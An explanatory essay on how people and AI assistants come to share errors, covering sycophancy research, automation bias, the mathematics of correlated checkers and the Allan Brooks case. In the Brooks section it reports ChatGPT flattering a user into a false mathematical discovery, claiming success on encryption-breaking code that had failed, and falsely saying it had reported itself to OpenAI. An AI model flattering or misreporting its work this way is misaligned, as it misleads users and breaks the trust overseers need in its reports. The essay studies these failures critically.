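# Shared errors in human-AI collaboration and the outside checks that detect them

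## What a shared error is and why a second checker may miss it too

A shared error is a mistake that both a person and an AI assistant accept, so neither prompts the other to correct it. Most AI assistants today run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by predicting what comes next. People use them to analyse data, write software, find sources and check proofs. People also ask them for a second opinion, which is little help if it rests on the same mistake as the first.

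Suppose a gym manager wants to know whether a new programme of classes got members to exercise more. The manager gives an assistant two surveys of the same 400 members, one from before the programme and one from after, and says that a zero means the member did no exercise that week. This is wrong for the first survey, where members could skip the question and the software recorded a zero for each of the 100 who did. The 300 who answered averaged four hours. In the second survey the question was compulsory, and the average was again four hours. The assistant treats those zeros as real answers, computes an average of three hours before and four after, and reports that exercise rose by a third.

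The manager is careful and asks for a check. The assistant reruns the calculation and gets the same figures, then rewrites the code differently and gets them again. The manager adds up a column in a spreadsheet and agrees. All three checks tested the arithmetic, which was correct, but none could have exposed the mistake because they all relied on the same assumption about what a zero meant. An outside check is a test of the work by a person, program, record or measurement that took no part in producing it. Here, consulting the software's manual or phoning ten of the members with zeros would have been enough.

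### Three routes to the same mistake

In the gym, the person made the mistake and the assistant adopted it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) shows how easily this happens with school word problems. One problem gave no prices. When the question first said that Jones was born in Ohio and then asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question first said that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. Four small and mid-sized open models pointed out the missing information 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could use the unsupported premise in a calculation. Madiraju grants that nobody had told the models to reject added premises, and that working from what the asker says is ordinary cooperation. The same can be said for the gym's assistant, but that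 doesn't make the gym's conclusion any sounder.

Training can add to this. After a model has learned to predict text (pre-training), developers train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then adjust it towards responses that score well. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that OpenAI scores responses on, among other things, whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. In April 2025 the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring and released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with whatever the user said or seemed to believe. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and thinks the ratings probably contributed to the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a possible mechanism. If the people who compare answers favour the ones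 that match a stated premise, the scoring system comes to give agreement higher scores, and further training makes the model agree more.

That account is probably incomplete. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, by Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), reports that models fresh from pre-training already lean towards a claim in the question, and lean further if a professor makes it. These models rarely drop a correct answer because the user objects, but every later version does. Yang and colleagues, however, saw freshly pre-trained models abandon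 correct answers at rates of 59% to 78%, though they used more elaborate rebuttals and had another model grade the replies. Neither paper supports the idea that sycophancy starts with users' ratings. Sycophancy also occurs outside small research models. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could talk popular models out of established climate facts.

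A shared error can also start with the assistant, when the person accepts its mistake. Automation bias, a term from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 paid raters on tasks such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. Without help, committees of three raters answered correctly on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. When raters saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale, that figure dropped to 20.6%. The overall score didn't reveal this loss, because assisted raters did better on the questions the model got right, and total accuracy barely changed (62.5% without help, 61.7% with it). The researchers cannot show that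 they assigned raters to the two conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop.

People do not always defer to AI. Alex Moehring, who studies human-AI collaboration at Purdue University, said in an interview that fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*). When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone.

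On the remaining route, the person and the assistant both held the mistaken belief before they started, because they learned it from the same sources. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a misconception that is common in textbooks or on the web can reach both parties separately. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this among forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. GPT-4o and two other models of its generation overestimated some topics more than others, and human forecasters before the release of ChatGPT had a similar pattern (a correlation of 0.87). This is consistent with the models inheriting the errors from their training data, but it is weak evidence, because the correlation rests on five topics and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The route still matters because a transcript of the conversation would not show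 either side giving way.

### How often two checkers miss the same error

Two checkers are independent when knowing that one missed an error does not change the chance that the other misses it. Error correlation, written φ, measures how far a pair departs from that: 0 for independent failures, 1 for identical ones. Let *a* be the share of errors that one checker misses and *b* the share that the other misses. Then

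P(both miss) = ab + φ√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

If the two checkers' misses were independent, the probability that both miss would be *ab*. The rest of the formula comes from the definition of φ, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables, "the first checker missed it" and "the second checker missed it". Their covariance is P(both miss) − *ab*. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations, √(a(1−a)) and √(b(1−b)), gives φ, and solving for P(both miss) gives the formula.

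If two checkers each miss one error in ten, then a = b = 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. At φ = 0, 1% of errors escape both checkers. That share rises to 4.6% at φ = 0.4, 6.4% at φ = 0.6, and 10% at φ = 1, the same share that one checker alone would miss. Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 100. An independent second checker catches 90 of those, while one with φ = 0.6 catches 36.

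The middle values are realistic. Shi and colleagues measured a φ of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models. The miss rates in their study were far higher than one in ten. The unaided committees were wrong on 37.5% of questions and Sonnet on 34.7%. If the two had failed independently, both would have been wrong on about 13% of questions, but both were wrong on 22%.

A more accurate second checker can therefore help less than a weaker one. Suppose the first checker still misses 10% of errors. If the second misses only 5% but has a φ of 0.6 with the first, 4.4% of errors get past both, compared with 2% if the second misses 20% but is independent. This choice comes up in practice if more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports.

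φ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. It can also fall below zero, which means the checkers tend to catch each other's misses. With two 10% miss rates, a φ of about −0.11 means that no error gets past both. Estimating φ requires a set of errors with a known ground truth (the correct answer, established by something other than the opinions under test), and researchers often get one by using planted errors, which are mistakes they insert on purpose. Part of any measured φ comes from difficulty, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that estimates of how much models agree beyond chance can nearly vanish if the analyst picks a different baseline for independence or a different set of models and questions. The escape rate is the same whatever causes the correlation, but the cause matters a good deal when choosing a remedy.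 It is also a reason not to apply a φ measured on one task to another.

People often behave as if φ were zero. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this as correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's answer as separate evidence although it overlaps with what they already knew, and so counts the overlap twice. Moehring described a case to Krass in which more than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with help from an AI that had looked at the same images. They weighed its assessment as if it duplicated none of their own information. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet on average its help did not make them more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, they did worse than with no help. Moehring attributes some of this to the radiologists giving the AI too little weight, so correlation neglect explains only part of the result.

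### When an AI's answer is sure to help

The formula requires φ, which people seldom know. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person can still rely on without knowing it. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate some quantity. The person knows how good their own estimates are and how the AI's estimates relate to them, but not how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. For example, a scientist choosing experiments can easily ask a model to forecast a hundred results and compare its forecasts with their own, but running the experiments to find out who was right is expensive.

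A person who knew all the statistics could gain from the AI whenever its answers added any information to their own, however correlated the errors were. A person who doesn't know them needs a rule for combining the two estimates that does at least as well as ignoring the AI, for any AI quality they consider possible. Byun and Wilder's rule removes the part of the AI's answer that the person's own estimate already predicts, then shifts the person's estimate by a deliberately small multiple of the remainder. They prove that this improves on the person alone if the AI's answers have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors do not correlate positively with the person's.

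If the errors do correlate positively, the room shrinks. Write δ for the smallest covariance the AI's answers might have with the truth, and γ for the largest covariance its errors might have with the person's errors. A guaranteed gain exists exactly when

γ < δ × (the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is noise)

If a quarter of the variance in a person's estimates is noise, the shared error γ must stay below a quarter of δ. If a better forecaster's estimates have only a tenth of their variance from noise, γ must stay below a tenth of δ. The limit on shared error is therefore stricter for more accurate people, and relying on the AI makes most sense for people whose own estimates are poor. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation. They extend the main results to yes-or-no investment decisions and to errors that do not follow a bell curve.

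They then checked which situation people are in, using two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. One dataset was ForecastBench, with 7,383 human forecasts of future events and data series. The other contained forecasts of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. Human and model errors were positively correlated in both datasets, at 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments.

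Some of the first figure's alarming size is probably an artefact. These figures are correlations between the sizes and directions of forecasting errors, a different measure from φ. On yes-or-no questions, the outcome itself enters both forecasters' errors, so two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. The lower figure, from experiments with numerical results, seems the better guide to shared mistakes, though it covers only one kind of question.

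Byun and Wilder also tried to remove the correlation by changing the prompt. On ForecastBench, asking the model to predict and correct human errors raised the correlation to 0.995, and asking it to reason as a contrarian only reduced it to 0.498. Of 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments turned the correlation negative, from 0.216 to −0.338.

In that one success, the weaker checker helped more. The contrarian prompt made the model's own forecasts worse, raising their mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But combining those forecasts with the human ones gave the lowest error of any prompt tried on that task, 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for recalibrated human forecasts alone. The prompt that made the model most accurate on its own reduced the combined error only to 0.00519. The best gain was about 6%, which is too small to base a review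 process on.

### The main kinds of outside check

If prompting the same assistant to disagree does not reliably work, the alternative is a checker that fails for different reasons, most obviously another person. A colleague may know what a zero means in that survey, but may also have learned the same mistake in the same place, and is open to automation bias after seeing the assistant's answer. Withholding that answer can help. Shi and colleagues point to earlier work in which people relied on a model more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

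Another model is cheaper and faster than a human checker, but its failures are likely to overlap more with the assistant's. It may also be poor at noticing omissions. Madiraju gave model judges worked solutions with a required step deleted, and the judges passed 78% to 99% of them. The judges were asked only whether the answer followed, so some of those passes are defensible where a reader could fill in the step.

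A record is a source that existed before the work did, such as a court database, a library catalogue or a software manual. Looking up a cited case can settle whether it exists, regardless of what the person and the assistant agree on. Someone still has to read the case to judge whether it supports the argument.

Measurement means checking the world directly, for example by calling the gym's members, taking a biopsy, or running a program on real inputs. It comes closest to ground truth but is usually the slowest and most expensive option, which is why people wanted a faster, cheaper check.

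In formal proof checking, a program such as Lean verifies that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The result isn't affected by fatigue or anyone's opinion. But the program checks the proof against a specification, the statement of what the proof or program is supposed to show, which a person or an assistant has to write. A formal proof could establish that the gym's code computes the average of the column while the column still contained the hundred false zeros.

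## Experiments comparing an AI partner with a human one

Human colleagues also share errors and often fail to catch each other's. Experiments can best isolate the effect of an AI partner by giving people the same wrong answer and varying only who they think produced it. Some experiments do this. Others have no human partner for comparison, so they show how people fail when working with AI but not whether they would do better with a colleague.

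### How human teams come to share an error

One way people come to share a partner's errors is conformity, which means changing an answer to match someone else's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. People changed about 4% of their answers when they could reconsider with no partner, and 11% when they saw that another participant disagreed.

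Teams also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but a different two of the eight good ones. Everyone in these groups also read all four of candidate B's good points but only one of the four bad ones. Together, the members still had all the information they needed to see that A was best.

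Groups whose members had read all the information chose candidate A 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Groups with divided information tended to choose the candidate who had the most support before the discussion. Stasser and Titus also tested what members remembered, and concluded that discussion had mostly preserved the members' distorted views of the candidates.

Their explanation is that members argue for the candidate they already favour, and that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others, then a fact that all four members know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows, although nobody learns anything from hearing the shared fact. Lu and colleagues later combined 65 studies of this kind. *Interpersonal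 heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided than when everyone had all of it.

Groups also have advantages. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* cites research from 1957 in which group members noticed and corrected mistakes more often than individuals did. A human colleague is a useful but unreliable check, and this is the standard for judging an AI partner.

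### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the most direct comparison, an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw an exercise in their own subject, with a student's five answers already marked right or wrong and a grade of 5 out of 10. That grade was too low for some teachers' exercises, which had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too high for the rest, which had only one and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI system had given the grade. Each teacher then entered their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

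When the grade was harsh, teachers missed the fair grade by an average of 1.384 points if they thought a colleague had set it, and by 1.584 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the error was 0.300 points larger when they thought an AI had set the grade (95% confidence interval 0.104 to 0.496), which is 22% of the average error when they thought a colleague had. Without the adjustment, the difference is 0.2 points, or 14%.

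The grade of 5 was three points too low. On average, teachers removed 54% of the error when the grade was labelled as a colleague's and 47% when it was labelled as an AI's. They left about half of the error in place under either label, even though they could work out the right grade by counting five marks on the screen. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes the result as a lower likelihood of correcting the AI, but the 22% figure measures how far the final grades stayed from the fair one, not how many teachers left the 5 unchanged.

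When the grade was generous, the label made no detectable difference. Teachers missed by 1.930 points with a colleague's grade and 1.813 with an AI's. The confidence interval for that comparison includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but an analysis of both versions together found that the label's effect depended on whether the grade was too harsh or too generous. People therefore don't always defer more to AI, which is consistent with the earlier finding that fact-checkers gave a confident AI too little weight.

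The teachers had taught for about 20 years on average, and the effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching. On harsh grades, it was statistically significant among teachers under 51 (0.463 points), those with postgraduate degrees (0.442), humanities teachers (0.533) and those confident with technology (0.486). It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology. These results are limited evidence that confidence with technology makes teachers worse reviewers, because an effect can be significant in only one of two groups even when the groups do not differ. Goulas and colleagues also warn that some of the confidence intervals overlap.

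Why the label mattered is less clear. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people read strictness in an AI as competence. The paper's statistical analysis attributes about 73% of the effect to the AI label raising teachers' opinion of the grader's ability. That is hard to reconcile with another finding the paper reports, that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after entering their own grade, and Silicon Canals points out that someone who has just let a grade stand has a reason to rate the grader well.

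Goulas and colleagues made the task artificially easy and had each teacher grade only one labelled exercise, so that any difference would come from the label. Tired teachers with forty essays and no answer key might rely on the AI more, or trust their own judgement more.

### How people learn a partner's bias

The teachers saw only one wrong answer, whereas Glickman and Sharot used their faces task to study what happens over hundreds of answers. First, 50 people each judged whether 100 sets of faces were more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were in fact more sad, but the participants called 53% of the sets sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad.

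The network exaggerated the bias because the judgements were noisy. People had been right only 63% of the time, so their answers gave limited information about which faces were sad, and the network could improve its predictions by leaning towards the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this explanation by retraining the network. Its bias stayed at 3 points when they used correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", but it called every set sad when they used random answers with the same tilt.

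New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had called 49.9% of sets sad. Once they were working with it, the share of "sad" among their initial answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had picked up its bias rather than copied its answers.

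In a parallel version with no AI, a second group of people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They called 54.8% of the new sets sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. A third group worked with people from the second group as partners and developed no measurable bias.

The network was more biased than the human partners, and participants also knew that it was an AI. To separate these effects, Glickman and Sharot added two groups with the labels swapped. The table gives the results for all four groups, each with 50 people. "Learned bias" is the rise in "sad" answers above the participants' own baseline.

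| Actual partner | What participants believed | Answers changed after a disagreement | Learned bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 (not significant) |

How often people gave way depended largely on what they believed about their partner. They changed about 32% of disputed answers when they thought the partner was an AI, whether or not it was. The bias they learned depended more on the partner's answers, although the AI label added to it as the session went on. This is good evidence that people can come to share an AI's errors more readily than a person's. However, participants saw each set of faces for only half a second, so they had little reason to be confident in their own view, and the network, unlike an AI assistant, never explained its answers.

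Glickman and Sharot also asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that always gave the true figure reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. One that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. The two algorithms influenced people to the same degree, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. If people underestimate how much a biased AI has influenced them, asking them about its influence is a poor check.

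### Whether a second person catches the errors

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier tested whether adding another person would reduce errors in aviation, where crews already relied on automated aids. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes a simulator task in which 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced when they needed to respond, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

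The aid also gave six false instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid still helped overall. Students responded correctly to 88.7 out of 100 events with it and 83.7 without it, so a manager looking only at the total would have missed the new kind of error.

Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using the aid. In the pairs, a pilot handled the controls while a co-pilot watched the same displays and did multiplication problems. Averaged across both kinds of crew, participants missed 1.85 of six events and followed 3.25 of six false instructions. Having a second person did not significantly change either result.

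If the two members of a pair had failed independently at those rates, and each had always spoken up, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six unannounced events and followed about 1.8 of the false instructions. A benefit that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews of each kind, though a small one might not have.

Some of the shortfall may come from the multiplication problems. Social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, may also contribute. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen when working in groups of three as when working alone. Skitka's study had no pairs working without the aid, so it cannot distinguish a problem with automation from an ordinary weakness of human teams.

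Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching students about two kinds of error, following an aid's false instructions and missing events it didn't mention, reduced only the first. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 false instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. Neither an order to verify every instruction nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. The training's limited effect makes sense because a false instruction gives people something to check, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid never mentions.

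Professional pilots also made both kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply have been more likely to feel accountable. Pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signals that had not been there. A reviewer's memory of checking something is therefore weak evidence that they did.

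### What changes how many AI errors people catch

If a second reviewer adds little, it might be easier to improve the review itself. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026) tested several ways to do this with 2,784 online workers. The workers saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and said whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures by hand to control the errors.

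Some workers only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type the correct one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for those who only flagged). Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on which mistake does more harm. It makes reviewers worse at catching an AI's errors, so it is a poor fit where that is their main job.

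Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the workers about AI a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But researchers can't randomly assign scepticism, so making an enthusiast more sceptical might not produce the same gain.

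A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most workers could not expect to win it, but paying for accuracy doesn't show reviewers what they have overlooked. Human groups have also failed to improve when paid. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid groups to find the best candidate in a task like Stasser and Titus's, and the groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

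The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as a company's emissions, although every screen showed those rules. A reviewer who doesn't understand the rule that an AI has broken is likely to make the same mistake.

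Beck and colleagues did not include a group who thought a person had extracted the figures. If a colleague had extracted them, the workers might have missed the same errors and the sceptics might have been just as critical.

### Which proposed differences these experiments measured

The experiments directly measured two differences between AI and human partners. In some circumstances people defer more readily to a partner they believe is an AI, and a network trained on human judgements can be more biased than the people who made them. There is less evidence for other proposed differences.

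An assistant can adopt a mistake in the user's description of a problem, as researchers measured with the invented price in the school problem. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases can then reinforce each other over a long exchange. But the students Stasser and Titus studied also built on what their group already believed. None of these experiments gave the same mistaken description to assistants and human colleagues and counted how often each objected, so they don't show that assistants are worse.

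An assistant may also have no independent experience of the situation. The gym's assistant had only the manager's explanation of what a zero meant. Glickman and Sharot suggest that people did not amplify the bias in the faces task partly because they drew on experience from outside the experiment, but did not test that explanation. A colleague's experience helps only if they mention it, and people in Stasser and Titus's groups often didn't. Asking each person privately what they know before the discussion might bring it out, but an assistant that has only the user's account has nothing more to add.

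AI assistants write fluently even when they are wrong, which could plausibly make their errors more persuasive. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* quotes researchers who argue that chatbots' authoritative tone gives them "an air of wisdom". None of these experiments tested this by varying how well a wrong answer was written. Fluency cannot explain why the Greek teachers corrected the AI less, because they saw the same exercise and the same grade under both labels.

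Finally, one assistant can serve many teams, so those teams may make the same errors. Experiments have tested parts of this argument. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which people choosing job candidates showed little bias on their own but followed a severely biased AI about 90% of the time. Glickman and Sharot found a milder effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men, and people who had seen such pictures became more likely to pick a White man as the probable financial manager.

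Coinciding errors are harder to find because they remove the disagreement that would otherwise reveal them. Suppose 20 schools use an AI that marks one kind of answer three points too low, and their teachers correct about half of that error, as the Greek teachers did. Every school's marks for that kind of answer end up about a point and a half too low, so comparing marks between schools doesn't reveal the error. Beck and colleagues similarly point out that agreement between reviewers of labelled data can overstate its quality if they all started from the same AI suggestions.

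A faulty answer key from an exam board would also lead separate teams to the same mistake, without any AI. These experiments don't measure how often using the same assistant leads separate teams to the same mistake in real work, or whether it does so more often than relying on the same textbook or expert.

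## A three-week conversation that confirmed a false discovery

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, had a longer conversation with an AI assistant than anyone in those experiments. He talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over 21 days, and came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new mathematics that could break the encryption banks and governments rely on. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

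Brooks later gave the New York Times the whole transcript, which contained 90,000 words from him and more than a million from ChatGPT. DT Next reprinted the newspaper's report as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

### How the belief grew

On May 6, after watching a video about pi with his son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for the newspaper, sees this exchange as the point where the replies turned from mostly accurate to flattering. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that ChatGPT told Brooks he had "pierced the veil" after the two had exchanged only 36 messages.

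Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT called the idea revolutionary, named it "chronoarithmics" and proposed uses for it. That first night, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

Brooks supplied a vague idea, and ChatGPT supplied the technical terms, code and claimed results that made it look like a discovery. Chatbots base each reply on the conversation so far, so what each side added influenced later replies. Toner compares this to actors improvising a scene, where telling a scene partner to get some sleep and talk to a friend would spoil the story.

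The claimed results did the most damage, because Brooks had asked for proof. ChatGPT first wrote real programs to attack encryption, but when those made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks had no training in computer science and couldn't tell that the reported success was false. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, looked at the formulas and programs for the newspaper and was not persuaded. He said they mixed up the precise technical meanings of terms with their informal ones.

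Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years according to Futurism, also went through the transcript and ran OpenAI's safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. Those figures cover a small part of the three weeks, and they don't measure whether the agreement was deserved. Adler also found that when Brooks finally demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, it told him that it had done so and that a person was reviewing his case. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT had no way to file such a report.

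### The checks Brooks tried

Brooks also sent screenshots of his ChatGPT conversation to four old friends, who were enthusiastic. One texted back, "You might be onto something!" But they were reading the same polished replies that had persuaded Brooks, so their agreement added little evidence that he was right.

Brooks's older brother told him to snap out of it. By then Brooks trusted ChatGPT more than he trusted his brother, and he told it what his brother had said. It replied with a long message that included a section on why he was not having delusions of grandeur. His brother was right, but Brooks had let ChatGPT interpret the warning when its own claims were in doubt.

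At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks wrote to security specialists and government agencies, and almost nobody answered. ChatGPT explained the silence as a sign of how serious his findings were. Milton describes one cryptography expert who did reply, sent puzzles for the new theory to crack, and then stopped responding. Such a puzzle is a good outside check because its solution is clearly right or wrong, but someone other than ChatGPT still had to compare the answer with the original message.

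Brooks also tried Google's chatbot, Gemini. His first question was leading, and Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, he would have a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". On May 24, troubled by the experts' silence, he opened a new chat and asked more neutrally how likely it was that someone who had built such a framework with ChatGPT was wrong. Gemini put the chance of a real discovery at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks spent the next half hour pasting each chatbot's messages into the other, until ChatGPT told him that none of it had been real.

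To test whether Gemini was simply the better mathematician, The New York Times gave excerpts of the conversation, each under 20 messages long, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Wherever the two models joined the conversation, they responded much as ChatGPT had. Google's chatbot could reject the story when it read a neutral summary and go along with it when it read the conversation. So how correlated two checkers' errors are depends on what they have read as well as on how their developers trained them. The newspaper didn't report how ChatGPT would have answered the neutral question, so the test doesn't show that any model that hadn't read the conversation would have done as well as Gemini.

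In November 2025 Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". His demands include damages, warning labels and an independent monitor. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. When Milton's article appeared in March 2026, OpenAI had not filed a defence, so no court had tested the allegations. In October 2026 the group representing Brooks, Tech Justice Law (2026), announced three more suits against OpenAI on behalf of others.

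Professionals disagree about Brooks's state of mind, which partly determines how far his case applies to other people. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks's therapist, who began seeing him in July, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. One case can't settle whether someone in good health and reasoning carefully would have reached the same false conclusion.

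### How a rational user can become certain of something false

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, approach that question with a simulation. Their user has no psychiatric symptoms and makes no mistakes in weighing evidence. The user and a chatbot discuss a claim that is either true or false, in rounds of four steps:

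1. The user states an opinion. Someone who is 70% confident in the claim asserts it 70% of the time and denies it the rest.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
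4. The user updates their confidence by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot picked at random.

Suppose the claim that a new theory works is false. In the paper's main simulations, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it. A fact that favours the theory is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the theory works as if it doesn't, so seeing one multiplies the user's odds that the theory works by 1.5. Seeing a fact against the theory divides those odds by 1.5.

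One such fact is weak evidence and raises a user's confidence only from 50% to 60%. But if favourable facts get 12 ahead of unfavourable ones, the odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is a confidence of 99.2%. An impartial chatbot would report a favourable fact only two-fifths of the time, so the chance of favourable facts ever getting 12 ahead would be (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

Sycophancy changes this because the evidence starts to depend on the user's opinion. A user who is 60% confident is more likely to speak up for the theory. That makes another favourable report more likely, which raises the user's confidence again. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate and counted how many users reached 99% confidence in the false claim. Even at a rate of 0.1, significantly more users reached that level than with an impartial chatbot. At a rate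 of 1, half of all users did. The paper cites measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in leading models.

Stopping the chatbot from making things up helps, but a chatbot that reports only true facts can still choose among them. If the user has just backed the theory, the chatbot can report a supporting fact whenever at least one of the two facts favours it, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact 40% of the time. A user who keeps backing the theory can therefore see more support than contradiction from true facts alone.

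Warning users also helps but doesn't solve the problem. In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as the conversation goes on. Far fewer of these users became certain of the false claim, but the number was still significantly above the impartial baseline at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5. It fell at higher rates, where the constant agreement was easy to notice, so a moderately sycophantic chatbot was more dangerous to these users than a blatant one.

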